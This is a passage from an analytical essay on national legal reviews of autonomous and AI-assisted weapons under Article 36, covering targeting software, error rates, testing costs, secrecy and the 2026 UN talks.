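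The campaign group Article 36 (2015) makes the more serious objection that nobody has explained how to assess the form or level of human control a weapon needs to be legal. Its 2016 paper also warns that reviews can focus narrowly on explicit prohibitions. Schmitt and Thurnher can answer that the law regulates the results of an attack and need not specify how much control a person keeps. But a reviewer has to approve or reject the weapon before there are any results, and existing law sets no error rate at which a weapon fails review.

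### Software that only recommends targets

Many military AI systems do not fire weapons. Buchan discusses three such systems that Israel used after its war with Hamas began in 2023. Lavender marks suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential targets, Gospel identifies buildings and other structures, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. Human analysts vet the suggestions from Lavender and Gospel, and officers make the final decisions.

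Buchan considers all three to be means of warfare because they help people find targets, even though the officer makes the final decision. Klaudia Klonowska, whom Buchan cites, reaches much the same result by arguing that using such software is at least a method of warfare, whether or not the software is a means, and that Article 36 covers both.

The classification matters more in the United States because its review policy is narrower. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence as a single weapon system because an unbroken chain runs from detecting a rocket to intercepting it. With Lavender, analysts and officers interrupt that chain. A similar American system might therefore fall outside the review policy, even though its mistakes could kill as many people as a faulty missile.

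Buchan excludes terrain-mapping software, along with navigation aids, from legal review, but faulty maps can contribute to strikes on the wrong target. The US government said its 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was a mistake caused partly by outdated maps. It would be safer to consider how a military will use the software, and to review a mapping program once planners rely on it to locate targets.

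A reviewer also needs to examine how people will use the recommendations. Analysts can sometimes catch errors in the underlying intelligence, but only if they see the evidence, rather than just a name and a score, and have time to check it. Buchan finds a risk in the very purpose of Where's Daddy?, because a person at home is likely to have family and neighbours nearby. The review should require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each strike and make commanders consider waiting or using a smaller munition.

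### Updates and continued learning

Buchan's test of "material change" assumes that someone changes the weapon. A system that keeps learning in service can change without anyone deciding to change it, and small adjustments may add up to a large one even if none is material alone. Australia's 2024 guide extends the review of autonomous weapons from inception through service, and Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders have argued for something similar. Buchan rejects continuous review as more than Article 36 requires.

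The disagreement is probably smaller in practice than in law. To know whether learning has materially changed a weapon, a ministry has to keep measuring the weapon's performance, which is most of what continuous review involves. Lewis's list includes a workable compromise: setting thresholds in advance for a further review or for switching the system off. A ministry could rerun the same tests after every update and hold another legal review if the error rate passed a fixed limit. It could also prevent the system from learning in the field and install only versions it has tested.

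A weapon can need another review even when its software hasn't changed. If the enemy starts disguising its tanks as lorries, the same program may start attacking lorries. Under Buchan's test, this is arguably not a change to the weapon, which is an argument for monitoring performance as well as modifications.

### An illustration: a munition that hunts tanks

Suppose, using invented figures, that a munition correctly recognises 95% of tanks and mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for tanks. The reviewer wants to know what happens when an army releases enough of these munitions over an area to strike every vehicle they identify as a tank.

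| Vehicles in the area | Tanks selected | Civilian vehicles selected | Civilian share of selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tanks, 1,000 civilian vehicles | 19 | 20 | 51% |
| 20 tanks, 10 civilian vehicles | 19 | 0.2 | 1% |
| 1 tank, 10 civilian vehicles | 0.95 | 0.2 | 17% |

These numbers are averages over many attacks. The munition is identical in every row, so the manufacturer could truthfully advertise 95% recognition even though the weapon hits more civilian vehicles than tanks on a busy road. An army that knew this could hardly claim to be directing such an attack at tanks. With ten civilian vehicles present, the weapon hits an average of 0.2 of them per attack, which means roughly an 18% chance of hitting at least one if the errors are independent.

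Under Jevglevskaja's reading of Article 36, the reviewer would probably not have to reject the munition outright, because a state could lawfully use it against a tank formation in an empty desert. Writing the conditions for its use is harder. The reviewer could limit the munition to areas where recent surveillance shows many tanks and very few civilian vehicles. A cap on civilian vehicles alone would not be enough, as the last row of the table shows.

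A time limit matters too, because the expected number of errors rises from 0.2 to about 4 if the munition circles for three hours and 200 cars carrying refugees drive into the area. The reviewer could require a short search time, a small search area and a way to call off the munition.

The 2% is an estimate from tests, and mud or snow might raise the rate to 10%. Errors may also cluster. If the sensor mistakes one model of farm vehicle for a tank, a village with ten of those vehicles could lose all ten. The reviewer should therefore limit approval to the terrain and weather tested, and ask for a new review after any update that affects recognition.

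The percentages also don't cover everything the law requires. A correctly recognised tank may be standing beside a hospital, or its crew may be surrendering. Lawyers usually apply proportionality to civilians harmed in an attack on a military target, but a misidentified car is itself the target, so the reviewer cannot simply count the 0.2 as incidental damage and weigh it against 19 tanks. The commander must still do everything feasible to verify the targets, and if a crewed aircraft could do that better at acceptable risk, the case for the munition weakens. If pilots would make more mistakes, Schmitt and Thurnher's argument about sparing civilians supports using the munition.

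### The same technology in a police drone

Suppose a police force wants an armed drone that recognises people carrying guns and shoots them, with the same error rates. In a crowd of 1,000 with one gunman, it would select about twenty unarmed people and usually the gunman, so no police reviewer could approve it.

Even perfect recognition would not make the police drone lawful. An enemy tank is generally a lawful target because of what it is, so classifying vehicles correctly settles much of the question of whether a machine may attack them. Police, however, may not kill people for belonging to a category. Casey-Maslen stresses in *Pandora's box?* that even when police shoot to save a life, the threat must be imminent. Recognising a gun does not establish such a threat, because the person holding it may be a hunter, an off-duty officer or a suspect about to put it down.

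People also make fatal mistakes in identifying threats. In 2005, London police shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes after mistaking him for a suicide bomber. Casey-Maslen cites the case to show that errors occur even under close surveillance. A machine might one day make fewer such errors, but it would still have to judge in each case whether the threat was imminent and whether a warning or an arrest would be enough. Its accuracy in recognizing guns is not evidence that it can make those judgments.

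The Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* warns against treating autonomous weapons purely as weapons of war, because humanitarian law is never the only legal framework for them and often not the main one. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* likewise expects their use to spread to policing and border control. The report it announces argues that these weapons would violate the rights to life, peaceful assembly, privacy and a remedy. For example, people may stay away from a lawful protest if an armed machine is scanning the crowd.

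None of this makes the tank munition unlawful in war. Casey-Maslen wrote in 2012 that he was not suggesting that human rights law generally outlaws a weapon that is generally lawful under humanitarian law. He also saw a risk in mixing the two bodies of law, because someone might try to extend the police's permission to use tear gas and expanding bullets to the battlefield.

The police reviewer should refuse any version that shoots at people without a human deciding to fire. The force might still get approval for an unarmed drone that alerts an officer to a possible gun, provided the officer sees the images and decides how to respond. It might also get approval for a drone that automatically brings down other drones near an airport, if the wreckage will not fall on anyone.

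## What national reviews can and cannot do

A state can restrict a tank munition or refuse a police drone only if it reviews weapons, and most states apparently do not. Around 2005, only nine of the Protocol's 166 parties had a formal, full-time review programme that outsiders could identify. The campaign group Article 36 reported in 2016 that fewer than thirty states had known review processes. *Keeping up with conflict* (2019), an article on the Australian think tank ASPI's Strategist site, gives a figure below twenty, with only Australia and New Zealand on record in the Asia-Pacific region. Buchan's 2026 figure is also below twenty.

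The counts measure slightly different things, so the lower recent figures are not evidence that any state stopped reviewing weapons. The counts also exclude any secret reviews. Even so, they are very low. The United States and Israel, which are known to conduct reviews, are outside the Protocol, so at most about one party in ten openly conducts the reviews that Article 36 requires.

More money, staff and cooperation could fix some weaknesses of national reviews, but others come from Article 36 itself and would remain even in a well-funded ministry.

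### The American and British procedures

In the United States, a military service that wants a new weapon sends its own lawyers a description of the weapon, its intended use and the test results. The lawyers check whether the law bans that type of weapon, whether the intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, and whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate. If the weapon passes, they identify any legal limits on its use.

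Many autonomous weapons face further checks under Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and replaced in January 2023. Before formal development begins, the weapon's sponsor has to show that the design will let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The sponsor also needs a testing plan and a preliminary legal review. The project then needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon reaches the troops, the sponsor needs realistic test results, another legal review and a second round of approval from senior officials.

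Some systems are exempt from the senior approvals, though not from legal review. A gun that protects a ship from incoming missiles while an operator watches is exempt, but a munition that searches a valley for tanks to attack is not. The directive does not define a minimum level of human judgment, so the officials must decide what is appropriate for each weapon.

In Britain, military lawyers from the three services conduct the reviews at a Ministry of Defence centre in Shrivenham. They advise at the main decision points in a purchase, and check whether a specific ban covers the weapon before they apply the general rules. Britain also sees value in considering human rights law, because soldiers on peacekeeping missions may use a weapon for police work, according to Boulanin's 2015 paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews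 in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*. British reviewers also consider how the law may develop, since the ministry does not want to buy a weapon that a treaty will soon ban.

Both countries consult lawyers early and again before a weapon enters service. But the lawyers work for the defence establishment that wants the weapon, and neither government routinely publishes the results of its reviews.

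### Staff, evidence and testing

Reviewing a neural network takes engineers as well as lawyers, but the known review teams that Article 36 described in 2016 were small and consisted largely of lawyers. Practitioners cited by Boulanin recommend consulting legal, operational, medical and technical experts and examining evidence from both the manufacturer and the intended user. If that evidence is not enough, the state should run its own tests.

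Several institutions train reviewers. GCSP's *Weapons Law and the Legal Review of Weapons 2025* describes a course that has run since 2011 with Swiss funding and assumes no knowledge of international law. The ICRC brought representatives of 13 countries together in Australia for three days in late 2018, according to ASPI Strategist. The Geneva Academy said Casey-Maslen's four-day course in June 2026 was about the legal frameworks governing weapons in peacetime and armed conflict. A small defence ministry can use such courses to train a competent lawyer fairly cheaply, but they don't provide the facilities needed to test weapons.

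Testing is expensive because it takes many trials to show that a weapon rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a ministry wants 95% confidence that a tank-hunting munition mistakes fewer than 2% of civilian vehicles for tanks. Testers would have to show it about 149 civilian vehicles, even if it made no mistakes. A munition with a true error rate of 2% would have roughly a 5% chance of passing that test (0.98 to the power of 149). Any mistake would increase the number of vehicles needed. To show an error rate below 0.1%, testers would need almost 3,000 vehicles without a mistake. They would then need more trials in snow, mud and woodland, and perhaps again after each major software update.

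A ministry that cannot afford this has to rely on the manufacturer's figures, which may come from tests of the munition on clear roads in summer. Casey-Maslen has pointed out the same problem in policing, where the UN's 2020 guidance calls for testing independent of the manufacturer. Article 36 does not require independent testing of military weapons.

Simulations are cheaper than field trials, but states disagree about how far to rely on them. According to automatic transcripts of the September 2026 UN talks on autonomous weapons (*Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026), Ukraine supported simulations that reproduce the actual circumstances of use, while Britain wanted to require simulations only "when necessary", because other evidence may be enough. In *Box IV* (2026), a March statement to the same expert group, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots warned that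 simulations can indicate only how simpler, deterministic systems will behave. This is too sweeping, since simulations can also expose failures in complex systems. But a system that passes may still fail in conditions the programmers did not think to include.

Boulanin argues that the cost of testing gives states a strong incentive to cooperate and share information. Three countries buying the same munition could divide the trials between them. Each could then apply its own law to the shared results, because the munition's error rate in snow, for example, is the same for all three even though their treaty obligations may differ.

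SIPRI has since looked more closely at procurement. According to a notice from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, a SIPRI report examines how states can change their buying procedures to meet their legal obligations on military AI. The report was the subject of a briefing in March 2026. Focusing on procurement is sensible because a buyer has the most leverage before signing the contract, when it could refuse to buy unless the manufacturer supplies test data and allows independent trials.

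Even with more money, states would be limited in what they could share. An army that reveals when its munition fails could help a possible enemy decide when to attack. Manufacturers also have commercial secrets to protect. At the September talks, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye insisted that nothing in the group's report should require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. States could still exchange test methods and summary results. This would help a small ministry a good deal, but its reviewers would have to trust figures they could not fully check.

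### Self-assessment and secrecy

Even a ministry with excellent engineers would be judging its own government's weapons, and Boulanin points out that there are no established standards for doing so. A state does not have to disclose a review or even reveal that one is under way. The NGO Article 36 adds that other states and organisations have no formal way to give evidence or object.

The ICRC has recommended that states consider sharing the result when a weapon fails its review, and that they review an approved weapon again if new evidence emerges after deployment. In 2016 the campaign group found no evidence that states were following this advice. It also noted a lack of evidence that reviews had kept problematic weapons out of service. A review that quietly ended a project might leave no public trace, so this second finding does not show that reviews fail. But secrecy makes it hard for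 governments that praise their reviews to prove that the reviews work.

Governments also read the duty differently. When Germany ratified the Protocol, it declared that the rules the Protocol introduced apply only to conventional weapons. Some states consider human rights law in their reviews, while others do not. Differing definitions can also change which weapons a policy covers. Boulanin compares the American definition of an autonomous weapon, which already covered some existing systems, with British doctrine from 2011, which reserved the term for machines with human levels of understanding. No such machine existed, so a British policy limited to autonomous weapons would not have covered any existing system. The general duty to review applies whether or not a weapon is labelled autonomous, but extra safeguards may depend on that label.

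In his openly available work, Casey-Maslen addresses secrecy only briefly, in a 2012 remark about the lack of published legal analyses of armed drones. He does not judge there whether national reviews in general are adequate.

### Better reviews or new rules

Article 36, the campaign group, argues that national reviews cannot settle whether autonomous weapons are acceptable, however well states conduct them. Only a state considering such a weapon will review it, but the consequences may fall on people elsewhere. The group also objects that reviewers look at one weapon at a time, whereas it worries about a general loss of human control over force. A ministry could approve ten systems, each with slightly less supervision than the last, without deciding how much supervision is enough. The group fears that early approvals would become precedents for later ones, and it does not think small teams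 of reviewers should decide the future of warfare.

Some states at the 2015 UN talks replied that wider use of reviews was a necessary step, particularly while no international agreement existed. One described the review process as "developed exactly for situations like the one we are now facing". Several also supported exchanging procedures and developing common standards. In September 2026, Britain similarly told the UN expert group that voluntary exchanges could build international confidence in how states review autonomous weapons.

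Scholars disagree about how uniform reviews should be. According to Boulanin, the weapons lawyer McClelland opposes a single system because each state has to fit reviews into its own way of buying weapons. W. Hays Parks, another weapons lawyer, thought that having a working programme mattered more than the form it took. That is good advice for a ministry with no reviewer, but it does not address the campaign group's point about human control.

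The disagreement depends on whether existing law already settles how much control a person must keep. Well-trained reviewers can apply a settled standard, but without one, even competent reviewers will reach different answers however well they are trained. The campaign group has the stronger case here. After years of discussion in the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), the group's draft *Rolling text* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The draft suggests measures such as limits on targets, duration and area, but a reviewer still has to decide how strict those limits should be.

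The group is less convincing when it says that improving reviews as a first step would divert resources from reaching an agreement. A treaty would need reviewers too, because someone in each ministry would have to decide whether a particular product broke the treaty's rules. The group also wants better reviews for all weapons, and suggests learning from the regulation of medicines, pesticides, nuclear power and police weapons. Its ideas include automatic reassessment when evidence of harm appears, independent bodies to enforce compliance, and clear political responsibility for the outcome. Article 36 requires none of these measures, but a government could adopt them without waiting for a treaty.

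### What the 2026 talks said about reviews

The expert group works under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. Its December 2025 draft recommended that states, "in addition to their legal obligations", review autonomous weapons and review them again after changes with a "significant impact" on targeting or expected effects. It also encouraged states to share their practices voluntarily. Stop Killer Robots objected in March 2026 that reviews are already a legal duty under the Protocol. It also wanted to delete "significant" because the word might let states avoid a second review too easily.

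The United Nations transcript shows that by 2 September the draft had replaced "should" with "must, in accordance with their legal obligations under international law". A speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security welcomed the change because most states have a legal duty to review. Ukraine pointed out that some states outside the Protocol have effective procedures while some parties have none. It thought the paragraph would not impose Article 36 on states outside the Protocol but could help an emerging international standard develop.

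The delegates also argued about when a modified weapon needs another review. Britain preferred to require one after a change with a "material" impact, a standard it said was more familiar to reviewers. The next day's United Nations transcript records that the chair had adopted "material" throughout the draft to avoid the ambiguity of words such as "substantially". This brings the language close to Buchan's test, though a reviewer still has to decide which software updates have a material impact. The chair had also reworded the paragraph on reviews to allow for states' differing legal obligations. The United States, speaking about the text as a whole, wanted it to distinguish accurately between existing legal duties and other commitments.

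According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye, which is not a party to the Protocol, said on 4 September that it read "must" in the compromise as describing only the duties each state already has. It did not accept that the wording reflected settled customary law. On that reading, the talks did not create a duty to review weapons for any state that did not already have one. The group reached consensus that night, the Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported.

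At the convention's review conference in November, the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, but did not turn the group's work into treaty negotiations. They left open whether the instrument would be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of treaty negotiations to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the early hours of 21 November, after the other delegations had weakened the proposal.

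A binding instrument could make some reviews much simpler. In August the ICRC (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. If a state accepted that ban, its reviewer could reject such a weapon at the first stage, as it could a laser designed to blind. Without the ban, the reviewer has to apply the general rules, and the ministry can reply that the weapon would be lawful in a place with no civilians.
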